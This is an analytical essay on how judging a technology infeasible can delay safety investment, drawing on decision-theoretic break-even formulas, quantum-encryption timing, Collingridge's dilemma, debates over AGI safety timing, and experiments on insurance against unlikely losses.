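# How beliefs that a technology is infeasible suppress early safety investment

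## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Governments, companies and researchers can sometimes prepare for a dangerous technology before anyone has built it, by funding research into defences, writing rules, or keeping sensitive findings secret. Often they do none of this. One explanation is that they do not believe the technology will ever work, so they put off precautions until it is too late if it does.

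The question has come up in several fields. In the late 1930s the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard disagreed about how seriously to take the chance of a nuclear chain reaction. In the 1980s the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular manufacturing, which means building products by mechanically controlling reactive molecules, and chemists later disputed whether it could work. People have a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, although surveys of experts define the term differently.

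A *feasibility judgment* is a belief about whether a technology can be built at all. A *timeline* is a belief about when the technology will arrive, if it can be built. *Safety investment* is funding, research, rules or secrecy that is meant to reduce a technology's harm and begins before that harm occurs.

### The chain

The claim has three causal steps. Judging a technology infeasible makes people less concerned about it, lower concern reduces investment in safety, and low investment leaves protection missing when the technology arrives. Any one of these steps can be false while the other two hold.

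In a hypothetical country, the prisons ministry depends on electronic locks, and engineers are arguing about a device that would open any such lock from across the street. The minister's advisers say the device is physically impossible, so the minister stops thinking about it and the ministry spends nothing on a lock that could resist it. Some years later, a company starts selling the device, and someone uses it to open the cells.

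Now suppose the minister accepts the advice but recognizes that advisers make mistakes, and thinks that even a 1% chance of every cell opening on the same night deserves attention. The minister is still concerned despite judging the technology infeasible, so the first link has failed. Whether people reason this way depends partly on whether they have a *threshold of concern*, a probability below which they treat a risk as zero. A minister with a 5% threshold would ignore the 1% chance.

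The second link fails if the minister never worries but a law requires the ministry to fund a defence against every threat on an official list that includes the device. It also fails if the ministry has no money, because it would have spent just as little had the minister been worried.

The third link would fail if the ministry spent nothing on the threat but was still safe because it had replaced its rusting locks with mechanical bolts that the device cannot move. It would also fail if no one could have designed the right lock without first seeing the device, because the cells would then have opened even with early spending.

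### Impossible, distant or harmless

People who decline to prepare for a technology may think that nobody can build it, that nobody will build it soon, or that it will do no harm. Debates about AI often fail to separate these beliefs, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered them one at a time in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). As an example of the first, he cited a report on AI's future by a group of AI researchers, which said superhuman robots were not "on the horizon or probably even possible", a phrase that also expresses the second belief. His example of the second was the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared such worries to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A common form of the third is that people can always switch the machine off.

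The belief that a technology is impossible should be distinguished from the belief that it is harmless, because different evidence would change each. A working prototype would refute someone who thinks the technology is impossible, but not someone who thinks it is harmless. The latter would spend nothing on safety even if the technology were due next year, so it would be a mistake to count them as an example of the first link.

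In practice the sorting is hard. In July 2026, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argued against a treaty banning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. Kaplan holds that self-improving software must run into limits, that machines with goals of their own are not in prospect, "much less anytime soon", and that a superintelligent system, if someone did build one, would wait for instructions. Any one of these claims might be enough to support the conclusion, so readers can't tell from the essay which one Kaplan's opposition rests on. Kaplan also wants regulators to test and approve the more powerful existing systems, and so does not oppose safety rules in general.

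The computer scientist Cal Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) fits the chain less neatly. Newport writes that nobody knows whether superintelligent machines are even possible, but calls for intervention against the leading AI companies anyway because reckless experiments in pursuit of superintelligence can do damage now. Newport judges feasibility to be low and is still quite concerned, but about a different harm. Whether this counts against the first link depends on which harm is measured. Rules adopted for Newport's reasons might also give some protection against superintelligent machines.

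### Lead time and warning time

When to start protective work depends on both the timeline and the work's *lead time*, the number of years from its start until it protects anyone. Russell points out that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin on a defence. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that a book needs about five years from first plan to real influence, and that founding a research field or rising through a government department also takes some years to pay off.

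*Warning time* is the number of years between general acceptance that a technology is feasible and its arrival. In the prison example, suppose a resistant lock takes twelve years to design and fit, and the device goes on sale four years after everyone agrees that it can work. A ministry that waits for agreement leaves its cells exposed for eight years. If *L* is the lead time, *W* the warning time and *E* the years of useful work already complete when acceptance comes, the gap in protection is *L* − *W* − *E* years, and there is no gap if that figure is zero or less. A mistaken judgment that a technology is infeasible does harm by keeping *E* at zero, but it leaves no gap if warning time is longer than lead time.

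Sometimes protection has to be in place well before the technology arrives. In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, the cryptographer Michele Mosca (2015) warned that quantum computers will break the public-key cryptography now in use, which lets strangers exchange secrets over open networks. Mosca added that systems meant to keep secrets for a long time must change their methods sooner than the rest. An eavesdropper can copy an encrypted message today and read it once a quantum computer exists. If changing the methods takes ten years and the messages must stay secret for fifteen, the work has to begin twenty-five years before quantum computers arrive.

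Warning time is harder to measure than lead time, since "general acceptance" has no clear date. Specialists may accept a technology's feasibility years before officials do, and a secret project may leave the public no warning at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that acceptance of AGI will come very late, because people will be able to dispute every sign of its approach until near the end. Some people hope that a small accident will settle the dispute. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists conditions for such an accident to help, including that it happens early enough for people to react. The paper says it is quite plausible that no such accident will produce an adequate response.

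*Social Control of Technological Risks* treats the difficulty of starting early as a dilemma of knowledge and control. People can still steer a technology while it is young, but they know little about its harms then, and by the time they learn what the harms are, it may be too well established to steer.

### Other reasons for spending little

Low early spending does not by itself point to a belief in infeasibility, because people may simply not care enough. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, traces the neglect of rare catastrophes to causes that operate even when everyone grants that the catastrophe could happen. People have no past example to call to mind, their concern does not grow in step with the number of possible victims, and the threat of punishment deters little when the disaster might destroy the courts. Familiarity also dulls concern. Scientific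 American's *Why Do White Men and Scientists Tend to Downplay the Risks* notes that the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill blamed complacency among executives, engineers and officials, at a time when the industry was already drilling. Yudkowsky adds that someone may privately take a danger seriously but keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. From outside, this is easy to confuse with indifference.

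A second possibility is a reasoned choice to wait. Ord's earlier essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), calls the main argument for waiting "nearsightedness". The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, so early work may go into the wrong risk or the wrong remedy, or into a task that later tools would make easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done decades ahead could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. But Ord also saw reasons to start early when work has to be done in sequence, or when it builds up skills, money or supporters for later use. Ord concluded that the general work should come first and most of the specific research should wait. Someone can follow this reasoning while firmly believing that the technology is feasible. Whether it is sound in a given case depends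 in part on the break-even probability, the chance of feasibility at which early work is just worth the resources it uses.

If people are deliberately waiting to start safety work, there should be evidence of it, such as a plan for when to begin. Yudkowsky argues that if aliens were due to land in thirty years, anyone who proposed doing nothing yet should have a schedule of what to start and when. Without a schedule, it is hard to tell whether someone is waiting or ignoring the problem.

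Others hold that no useful work can be done yet. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists this view separately from doubts about the danger, since some people share the worry about superintelligence but think safety research is impossible until such a system exists to experiment on. The computer scientist Michael Littman, quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), called serious study of AGI safety "futile" without an understanding of AGI. If Littman is right, the third link fails, because early money would have bought no protection. Yudkowsky replies by pointing to published research programmes, and suggests that anyone who finds them worthless should spend two hours trying to think of something better. Yudkowsky also suspects that "nothing to be done" is a comfortable belief for researchers who would rather work on something else.

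Self-interest is the explanation that causes the most trouble for the claim. The Cry Wolf Project's *Technically Unfeasible* collects statements by companies opposing safety rules. In 1972 the president of an asbestos textile firm called a proposed limit on fibres "impossible to meet", and in 1989 Ford told a committee of the US House of Representatives that it lacked the technology to comply with clean-air rules. These statements concern the feasibility of a safeguard, not of the technology that needs it. But a person with money or standing at stake has a similar motive to call a hazard impossible. Russell suspects that some AI researchers began to deny that their field could reach its own goal because they took talk of risk as an attack on the field.

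The claim is that people conclude a technology is infeasible and therefore decline to prepare. But people with an interest in not preparing may decide against it first and then judge the technology infeasible to justify that decision, perhaps sincerely. In both cases, doubters would spend less than believers. One way to distinguish the two is to see what happens after someone refutes the judgment. Spending should rise if the judgment was the cause, but if interest was the cause, the same people will find another reason not to spend.

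### What each kind of evidence can show

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, can be used to work out how unlikely a technology must be before ignoring it makes sense. Finding out whether any ministry or laboratory has fallen short of this standard requires observation.

Controlled experiments are the strongest test of the first link. A researcher can tell one group of volunteers that a danger is very unlikely, tell another group that it is more likely, and compare how much each will pay for protection. Because the volunteers are assigned to groups at random, their prior interests cannot explain the difference. The weakness of these experiments is that volunteers usually choose alone, for small stakes and within the hour, whereas a government decides through committees over years.

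Surveys of people whose opinions matter, such as AI researchers, can compare each person's feasibility judgment or timeline with their level of concern, but cannot show which came first. The results also depend on wording, because answers based on different definitions of AGI may not be about the same technology. Spending records help test the second link, from concern to spending, though budgets also change for many other reasons.

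Only case histories follow the whole chain through to the arrival of a technology. Dated letters, patents and budgets can show whether a judgment of infeasibility came before or after a decision not to prepare, which is the best available check on whether the decision led to the judgment instead of the other way around. Archives cannot show what the same officials would have done if they had held the opposite belief. Cases in which people took precautions in advance partly fill this gap, because they show what was possible when doubt did not prevail or did not matter.

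Scored forecasts, meaning predictions that someone has checked against events, can show how often judgments of infeasibility turn out to be right, but not how those judgments affected budgets. Without such forecasts, a historian cannot tell whether a decision not to prepare was foolish or was reasonable but turned out badly.

Case histories also suffer from *selection by outcome*, the bias that comes from choosing cases because one already knows how they ended. Suppose experts declare a hundred technologies impossible, and ninety-five of them never appear. The famous quotations come from the other five, so someone who learns the subject from those quotations will conclude that experts who say "impossible" are always wrong, when in this example they are right 95% of the time. The ninety-five correct predictions leave little record, since few people write histories of defences that turned out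 to be unnecessary. Knowing the ending also distorts how readers see a single case because, as Yudkowsky observes, they know which signs mattered and people at the time did not.

One solution is to choose cases by features that were visible before the outcome. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* tries to do this for past efforts that resemble work on AI safety. Its criteria are a novel danger, little concern among well-credentialed scientists, a complicated prediction, a remedy useful for little else, little feedback along the way, and a start at least fifteen years before the expected event. If few such efforts have succeeded, AI Impacts wants to know whether this is because people seldom make them or because they tend to fail. The criteria don't require that the danger proved real, but all four examples on the page concern nuclear weapons, which worked. Warnings about weapons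 that never worked could fit the criteria equally well but are much harder to find.

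## When doubt about feasibility justifies waiting

If a ministry prepares for a device that nobody can build, it wastes its money. If it doesn't prepare and somebody builds the device, it pays for the damage. The larger the cost of the damage compared with the cost of preparing, the more unlikely the device has to be before waiting makes sense.

### The break-even probability

Suppose the prisons ministry can pay a cost *c* now for locks that resist the device. If the ministry waits, it pays nothing unless the device appears. With probability *p* the device does appear, and the ministry then has to buy the locks anyway and also suffers damage *D* from escapes while engineers are still fitting them. Acting now costs *c* for certain, and waiting costs *p*(*c* + *D*) on average. Waiting is cheaper when

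*p* < *c* / (*c* + *D*).

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*. If the locks cost £1 million and the escapes would cost £19 million, it is 1/20, or 5%. A minister who thinks the device has a 3% chance of appearing should wait, but one who thinks it has a 10% chance should buy the locks, even though the device will probably never appear.

Suppose the minister's advisers put the chance at 1% when it is really 10%, meaning that one in ten devices with similar evidence behind them turns out to work. The minister expects waiting to cost £0.2 million on average, but it costs £2 million, which is £1 million more than the locks. Nine times in ten, nothing happens and the decision looks sensible, but the tenth time the ministry loses £20 million. The opposite mistake, judging the chance to be 10% when it is 1%, wastes £0.8 million on average. Judging the chance to be 1% when it is 4%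 wastes nothing, because waiting is the right choice in either case.

The probability *p* depends on both whether the device is feasible and when it would arrive. If the device has an even chance of being feasible, and a feasible device has a 10% chance of arriving while the locks are in service, *p* is 5%. It must also include the chance that the advisers are wrong. Suppose they argue that the device is impossible, one such argument in ten contains a mistake, and the device has an even chance of appearing if their argument fails. Then *p* is again 5%, and the minister is exactly at break-even despite being 90% confident in the argument.

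### Relaxing the assumptions

The formula assumes that early work succeeds. Engineers who have never seen the device may design the wrong lock, and the ministry would then pay for the early work and still bear the later costs. If early work succeeds with probability *s*, the break-even probability becomes *c* / [*s*(*c* + *D*)]. It doubles to 10% if *s* is 50%, and rises to 50% if *s* is 10%. If *s* is below 5%, early work is not worth paying for even if the device is certain to come. Michael Littman thought that serious study of AGI safety was futile before anyone understood the technology. Someone who takes that view of a technology is setting *s* close to zero, and can justify waiting without doubting that the technology is feasible.

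The formula also treats a pound lost in twenty years as equal to a pound spent today. A ministry that could invest its money at 3% a year would value a loss twenty years away at about 55% of its face value, which raises the break-even probability to about 9%. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives another reason to discount, which is that an unforeseen event may ruin long preparations before anyone needs them.

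The price of the locks may also change, but this matters much less when *D* is large. The break-even probability rises only to 5.2% if better tools cut the later price to a fifth, and falls to 4.2% if haste makes the locks five times as expensive.

The damage *D* matters far more, and it depends on lead time and warning time. Escapes happen only while protection is missing, and in the earlier example a lead time of twelve years and a warning time of four left the cells exposed for eight. If the £19 million of damage is spread evenly over those eight years, other warning times give these results:

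| Warning time (years) | Years without protection | Damage *D* (£ million) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 28.5 | 3.4% |
| 4 | 8 | 19 | 5% |
| 8 | 4 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 2 | 4.75 | 17% |
| 12 or more | 0 | 0 | 100% |

With twelve years' warning, the ministry loses nothing by waiting, even if it is sure the device is coming. Two officials can therefore agree on the probability and still disagree about waiting, because they expect different amounts of warning. An official who says there will be plenty of time to react needs evidence for that, and evidence that the device is unlikely doesn't support the claim. The table also assumes that damage occurs at a steady rate. If most of the harm would happen on the first night, a shorter gap would help very little.

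Finally, the ministry could pay for a study of whether the device can work before buying all the locks. Suppose *p* is 4%, so that waiting costs £0.8 million on average. If a £100,000 study could settle the question early enough to fit the locks in time, the ministry could buy them only if the answer was yes, and its average bill would be £140,000. Real studies are less conclusive, but even a much weaker one would be worth the money here. When the probability is below break-even, investigating may still be worthwhile even if the expensive work can wait.

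### Encryption and Mosca's inequality

Encryption is a real case in which managers can fill in some of these numbers. Mosca expressed the warning about quantum computers as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years for which messages must stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and *z* the number of years until a quantum computer can break it. An organisation is in trouble if

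*x* + *y* > *z*.

The reason is that the organisation sends its last message under the old encryption *y* years from now, and that message must stay secret for another *x* years. If *x* = 15, *y* = 10 and *z* = 20, a message sent today is safe because it only has to stay secret until year 15. A message sent in year 7 has to stay secret until year 22, but an eavesdropper who has kept a copy can read it in year 20. Everything the organisation sends between years 5 and 10 is exposed, a period equal to the five years by which *x* + *y* exceeds *z*. If *z* were 12, even messages sent today would be exposed.

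The replacement time *y* is long because so many other systems depend on encryption. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* contrasts ordinary software bugs, which programmers can patch once they find them, with cryptographic foundations, which take many years to replace.

Nobody knows *z*, so the decision depends on the probability that *z* is less than *x* + *y*. For the organisation above, this is the probability that a capable quantum computer will exist within 25 years. A company whose secrets lose their value after one year needs to consider only the next eleven years. The same expert could therefore sensibly advise the organisation to start now and the company to wait. Being 95% sure that no such computer will exist within ten years is not enough to justify waiting for the organisation, because it also needs an estimate for the following fifteen years.

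Early work on quantum-resistant encryption was also more likely to succeed than early safety work on most technologies. Organisations knew what kind of attack to expect before anyone had built a quantum computer that could carry it out. Mosca wrote that viable replacements for vulnerable encryption were available, though adopting them would be slow and difficult, and organisations have since begun to do so.

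### Collingridge's dilemma of control

People usually know little about the harm a new technology will do. This problem is central to *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, which introduced the dilemma of knowledge and control.

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Later generations knew about the harms but found cars hard to change because other technologies had come to depend on them. In terms of the formula, *s* is low at the start because people do not know what to protect against, and later costs are high because the technology has become entrenched. Doubts about feasibility make it even harder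 to know what to protect against, since few people study the harms of something they do not expect to exist.

Collingridge would have rejected the formula itself. He thought trying to minimise expected cost was hopeless because nobody can put a useful probability on the consequences of a young technology. People should instead, in his view, prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where they can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. For example, the prisons ministry might buy locks with replaceable parts without trying to guess which device will appear. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling list what he thought made technologies hard to correct, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Where the cost of correcting a mistake is unknown, Collingridge recommended options with low fixed costs.

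Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much of it to buy without some idea of how likely and how serious mistakes will be. If replaceable parts double the price of a lock, the ministry still has to estimate *p* and *D*. Croy adds that complete ignorance would give no reason to prefer the flexible option over one chosen at random. For most technologies, our knowledge falls between complete ignorance and reliable prediction. A rough range for *p* is then often enough, because the decision depends only on whether the range lies above or below the break-even value.

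Experience since 1980 also counts against the strictest version of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways, such as through emissions or waste, which regulators can predict without fully understanding the technology. Regulators have struggled more when the mechanism of harm is new, or when a technology consists of broad capabilities with no clear boundaries. Early safety work on these technologies is more likely to address the wrong risks.

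Preparing can also do harm. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the hedging circle, in which energy planners made generous forecasts of demand and built power stations just in case. Consumers responded to the extra supply by using more, which made the forecasts seem right. Research into resistant locks could have a similar effect if it showed other people how to build the device, and the ministry would have to count that risk against acting early.

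### Which work to do first

Ord estimated that specific research may be worth less than a tenth as much if done decades early. In the 2014 essay, he also estimated that general work that increases future resources or corrects the direction of the whole effort might be worth ten times as much if done early. For instance, an hour spent recruiting people could lead to a hundred hours of later work.

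Putting Ord's tenth into the formula as *s* = 0.1, which would give a break-even probability of 50%, would be too simple because the estimate also allows for the possibility that the researcher has chosen the wrong risk, which *p* partly covers. The estimate also depends on having a long time to wait, since Ord relied on a survey in which experts gave 2040 as the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI. Ord made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, much like the ministry's £100,000 study. A reader replied that concrete research also attracts people who want to do research, whereas talking about future research attracts people who like to talk.

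Cotton-Barratt found a consideration that favours specific work now. If AI arrives soon, few people will have had time to work on its safety, so each contribution is a larger share of the total. Cotton-Barratt compared a little extra work aimed at AI arriving within twenty years, called *S*, with the same amount of work aimed at AI arriving twenty to seventy years ahead, called *L*. The model assumes that each doubling of the total work on a problem adds the same amount to the chance of solving it. The value of the *S* work divided by the value of the *L* work is then

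[*p*(*S*) / *p*(*L*)] × [*n*(*S*) / *n*(*L*)] × [*r*(*L*) / *r*(*S*)],

where *p* is the probability of facing the problem, *n* is how relevant today's work will be to it, and *r* is the total amount of work that people will do on it before they need a solution.

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios, which multiply to 3.3. These estimates make work on the early scenario about three times as valuable as work on the later one, even though the researchers thought the early scenario less than a quarter as likely. A second model assumes that work done today attracts more work later. It replaces the last two ratios with the ratio of work already done on the two problems, for which the median estimate was 3. The product is then 0.66, which makes work on the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable.

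These figures are rough. Each ratio is based on five to eight people's estimates, and the estimates for *r*(*L*) / *r*(*S*) ranged from 1.4 to 30. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work was hugely better than the other, and that early scenarios might be getting too little attention. Someone who now thinks the two periods are equally likely would replace 0.22 with 1, and the early scenario would then come out ahead in both models, by factors of 15 and 3.

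Cotton-Barratt left out the possibility that AI never arrives, but similar reasoning applies to feasibility. If almost everyone dismisses a technology, almost nobody works on protection against it. Under the doubling assumption, going from one researcher to ten improves the chance of success as much as going from ten to a hundred. Widespread disbelief can therefore make a small early programme a better use of money, even if the disbelief is mostly justified. The break-even formula does not capture this effect because it models protection as a single purchase.

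Cotton-Barratt also explains why people might avoid working on unlikely scenarios even when the work is worthwhile. A scenario correctly given a 1% probability will usually not happen, and in hindsight its probability will often seem to have been close to zero. It is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste of time afterwards. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* later modelled when philanthropic funders should spend and concluded that they should probably be spending more now.

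By 2026 Ord was warning against the opposite misuse of uncertainty, which is to treat it as a reason to carry on as before. In *Broad Timelines*, a mayor hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but changes nothing because the experts also consider it credible that the volcano won't erupt. Ord thinks government ministers may treat uncertainty about AI in the same way, and argues that waiting won't help them because the uncertainty is unlikely to clear until AI is already transforming the world. Ord recommends that governments do more to prepare for AI arriving early, but suspects that some people who already work on AI risk have gone too far and are simply betting on early arrival.

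### Speculative ethics and scarce attention

Alfred Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007) makes the most direct case for tying concern to feasibility. Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, criticises arguments that start with a technology that might become possible, then treat it as on its way and demand action. One of his examples is the argument that if molecular manufacturing is achievable within twenty to fifty years, people must prepare for an age of global abundance. Another is that if science can extend life indefinitely, objecting to the research is tantamount to murder.

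Nordmann illustrates this with the draft minutes of a workshop on connecting brains to computers. Paralysed patients could spell out words by concentrating, at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute about four years later. The minutes suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, communication might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann answers that operating a spelling device by concentration is not an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so there is no trend to extend. In other cases, people assume that engineers can build a technology if no law of nature forbids it, and both mistakes make *p* too high.

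Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is a scarce resource, and that remote possibilities use it up. Ethicists who debated mind-reading machines could have been examining deep-brain stimulation, in which doctors use implanted electrodes to change patients' movements and moods. The formula can include this as a higher cost of acting. Suppose the engineers who would design the new locks are also the only people who can repair the old ones, and that taking them off repairs leads to escapes that cost £3 million. Acting now then costs £4 million. If diverting them later would also cost £3 million, the break-even probability rises from 5% to about 17%. But if the device could do £4 billion of damage, the break-even probability would be only 0.1%. Scarce attention is a reason to demand a higher probability before acting, but how much higher depends on the possible damage.

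The philosopher Rebecca Roache made a similar point in a 2008 reply to Nordmann, arguing that ethicists should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, which need not be what is most current or most likely. If an outcome would be bad enough, weighing costs and benefits can favour preparing for it even when it is very improbable. She also warned that a ban on speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance. Her position fits the formula better than a rule that excludes unlikely futures does, but it depends on estimates of *p* and *D*, and Nordmann's examples show how easily enthusiasm can inflate *p*.

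They disagree most about who bears the burden of proof. Nordmann quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that assuming AI was impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that people should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann compares this argument to that of creationists who demand equal standing because biologists cannot offer absolute proof. Nordmann is right that being unable to rule something out does not make it likely, since a one-in-a-billion chance cannot be ruled out either. But Bostrom's conclusion did not require equal odds, only a probability high enough to be worth thinking about, and thinking takes fewer resources than most preparations.

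This example now counts against Nordmann. Ord reports in *Broad Timelines* that a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that the leading AI systems already count as AGI, though he considers this debatable. But one example cannot settle the general question, and nobody has achieved indefinite life extension, which Nordmann doubted in the same paper.

Nordmann suggests identifying the futures that deserve attention by looking at the visions behind research that is already funded. His model of proper concern is global warming, where the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. This rule works well when harm builds up gradually. For a technology that arrives suddenly or in secret, it delays concern until development has started, when the warning time may already be shorter than the lead time. Roache also notes that people's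 sense of how likely a scenario is depends partly on how much they want it. A rule that admits only credible threats could therefore exclude the unwelcome ones.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

When the possible damage is enormous, the formula can justify spending to prevent even very unlikely disasters. If a disaster would cost ten million times as much as preventing it, the break-even probability is about one in ten million, so anyone with a frightening enough story could claim the ministry's budget. Some philosophers avoid this problem by treating probabilities below a certain level as zero.

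The idea of ignoring very unlikely outcomes began with a gambling puzzle, the St Petersburg paradox. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays £2 if that happens on the first toss, £4 on the second, £8 on the third and so on. Each possibility adds £1 to the average winnings, so the average is infinite, yet nobody would pay a fortune to play. Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting* traces the idea to Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1714, and its current name to a 2019 paper by the philosopher Bradley Monton. The naturalist Buffon set the cut-off at a probability of 1 in 10,000. At that level only the first thirteen tosses count, so a fair price for the game is £13.

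Cut-offs this low would change few decisions about technology. In the prison example, the break-even probability is 500 times Buffon's cut-off, so a minister would already wait at any probability low enough to be rounded down to zero. Rounding down changes the decision only if the damage is more than about 10,000 times the cost of prevention. It does not justify an official treating a 1% chance of catastrophe as zero. Buffon was also proposing how people should choose, whereas experiments on people's threshold of concern measure how they do choose.

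Critics have found problems even with very low cut-offs. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, which defends Bernoulli's idea, considers the objection that results depend on how finely the possibilities are divided. Suppose a lock-opening device has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing, split equally among twenty possible designs. Each design then has a 1 in 20,000 chance, so a ministry that applied Buffon's cut-off to each design separately would ignore them all. Small risks also accumulate. If a ministry faced a thousand independent threats, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in a given year, the chance of at least one occurring that year would be almost 5%.

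The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2022) thinks the biggest objection to ignoring small probabilities is that the risks add up over a long run. He suggests limiting the values of extreme outcomes while leaving their probabilities alone. A very unlikely catastrophe would still count, but it would be treated as only as bad as the worst outcome that is not so unlikely. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the de minimis principle*, reject cut-offs altogether. They argue that any such rule either excludes risks that nobody should ignore, such as a person's certain death, or is too demanding for people with ordinary information and abilities to use. If a pollutant gave each of ten million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying, each person's risk would fall below Buffon's cut-off, but ten people would be expected to die.

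Martin Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, keeps the idea of negligible risk but judges whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be, rather than how probable. A particular ticket winning the lottery, for example, is improbable but quite normal. This standard might separate two kinds of doubt about feasibility, since a device that broke a well-tested law of physics would be highly abnormal, whereas one that engineers had merely failed to build so far might not be.

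Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* makes a different distinction, between small objective chances, as in a lottery, and small degrees of belief that reflect uncertainty about how the world is. Most doubts about feasibility are of the second kind, because the technology either can work or cannot. This gives Nordmann a better argument than improbability alone. If someone guesses "one in a million" without evidence, multiplying that figure by a vast *D* gives a number that means very little. But the argument applies only to such guesses, and is much weaker where specialists disagree or have identified a possible way to build the technology.

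Anyone who uses a cut-off must also decide which probability to compare with it. According to *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities does not justify ignoring the risk of human extinction. Part of the argument is that $1 billion spent on AI safety would plausibly reduce that risk by at least 1 in 100,000, which the summary calls a conservative estimate. If the reduction were exactly that size, a funder who considered only the effect of its own $1 billion would refuse the work under Buffon's cut-off but could fund it under the mathematician Condorcet's, which was 1 in 144,768. If a hundred such funders each refused, they would together turn down work that could have reduced the risk by far more than either cut-off.

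## Experiments on small probabilities and forecasts of arrival

Buffon and Condorcet each proposed a probability below which people should ignore an outcome. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have studied which outcomes people do ignore, mostly by offering volunteers insurance against losses of known probability. More recently, researchers have told people that AI may soon take over their jobs, then asked what they want the government to do about it. Both kinds of experiment test whether people are less concerned about a danger they think is unlikely or distant.

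### Insurance against unlikely losses

Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977), in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, asked volunteers to imagine drawing balls from a set of urns. According to Theil's *To Insure or not to Insure?* (2000), each urn held 1,000 balls, and volunteers lost points only if they drew a blue ball and had not bought insurance for one point. One urn held a single blue ball with a loss of 1,000 points, and another held 250 blue balls with a loss of four points each. The average loss without insurance was one point for each of the six urns, so the price of the insurance was always fair. The volunteers bought less insurance as the losses became rarer and larger, although someone who dislikes risk should be keenest to insure against the single blue ball, which carried the largest possible loss.

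These volunteers had nothing at stake, so the researchers also designed a computer game about running a farm, described in Kunreuther and Slovic's *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* (1977). Players spent five hours choosing crops, fertilisers and insurance, and their pay depended on how well they did. The rarest of five natural hazards had a 1 in 500 chance and would cost $247,500, enough to lose the farm. The most common had a 1 in 4 chance and would cost $1,980. The average loss from each hazard was $495, and insurance against it cost $500. A player who cared only about average cost would have bought no insurance, but one who wanted any should have insured against losing the farm first. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, report that 73% of players insured against the small, common loss and only 33% against losing the farm.

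Theil reports that Hershey and Schoemaker (1980) found the opposite preference when they stated losses in money instead of points. Loubergé and Outreville (1994) also found this opposite preference when they asked about one loss at a time, but when they asked about all the losses together, 40% to 60% of volunteers bought insurance whatever the probability. Theil then asked 118 students in Vienna a set of grouped questions, with amounts in money and probabilities as losses per thousand. The students preferred to insure against the rare, large losses.

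| Probability of loss | Insured in the farm game (Slovic and colleagues) | Insured in Vienna at a fair price (Theil) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | – | 59.8% |
| 0.2% | 33% | – |
| 0.5% | – | 59.0% |
| 1% | 45% | 57.3% |
| 5% | 52% | 41.9% |
| 10% | 49% | 36.8% |
| 25% | 73% | 28.2% |

Theil concluded that the 1977 preference resulted from how the researchers had presented the odds and the amounts. Economists who later ran the test with money that volunteers had earned in a quiz also saw more people insure against the rarer losses. But Theil compared only questionnaires, and presentation is a less convincing explanation for the farm game, where the losses were in dollars and affected the players' pay. The results may differ because the players had many other decisions to make, while the students had only the insurance to think about. A ministry that hears about an unlikely device is also busy with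 other things, so its position is closer to that of the players.

Averages can also hide a split between two groups of people. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had volunteers bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the average loss except at 1%, where some volunteers bid nothing and others bid far more than the 4 cents the insurance was worth. The researchers then kept the probability at 1%, raised the loss to $40, which made the insurance worth 40 cents, and ran 50 rounds of bidding. The volunteers split in the same way, and their bids did not converge with experience. People may not learn much about a 1% risk from 50 rounds, since there is a 60% chance that the loss never happens.

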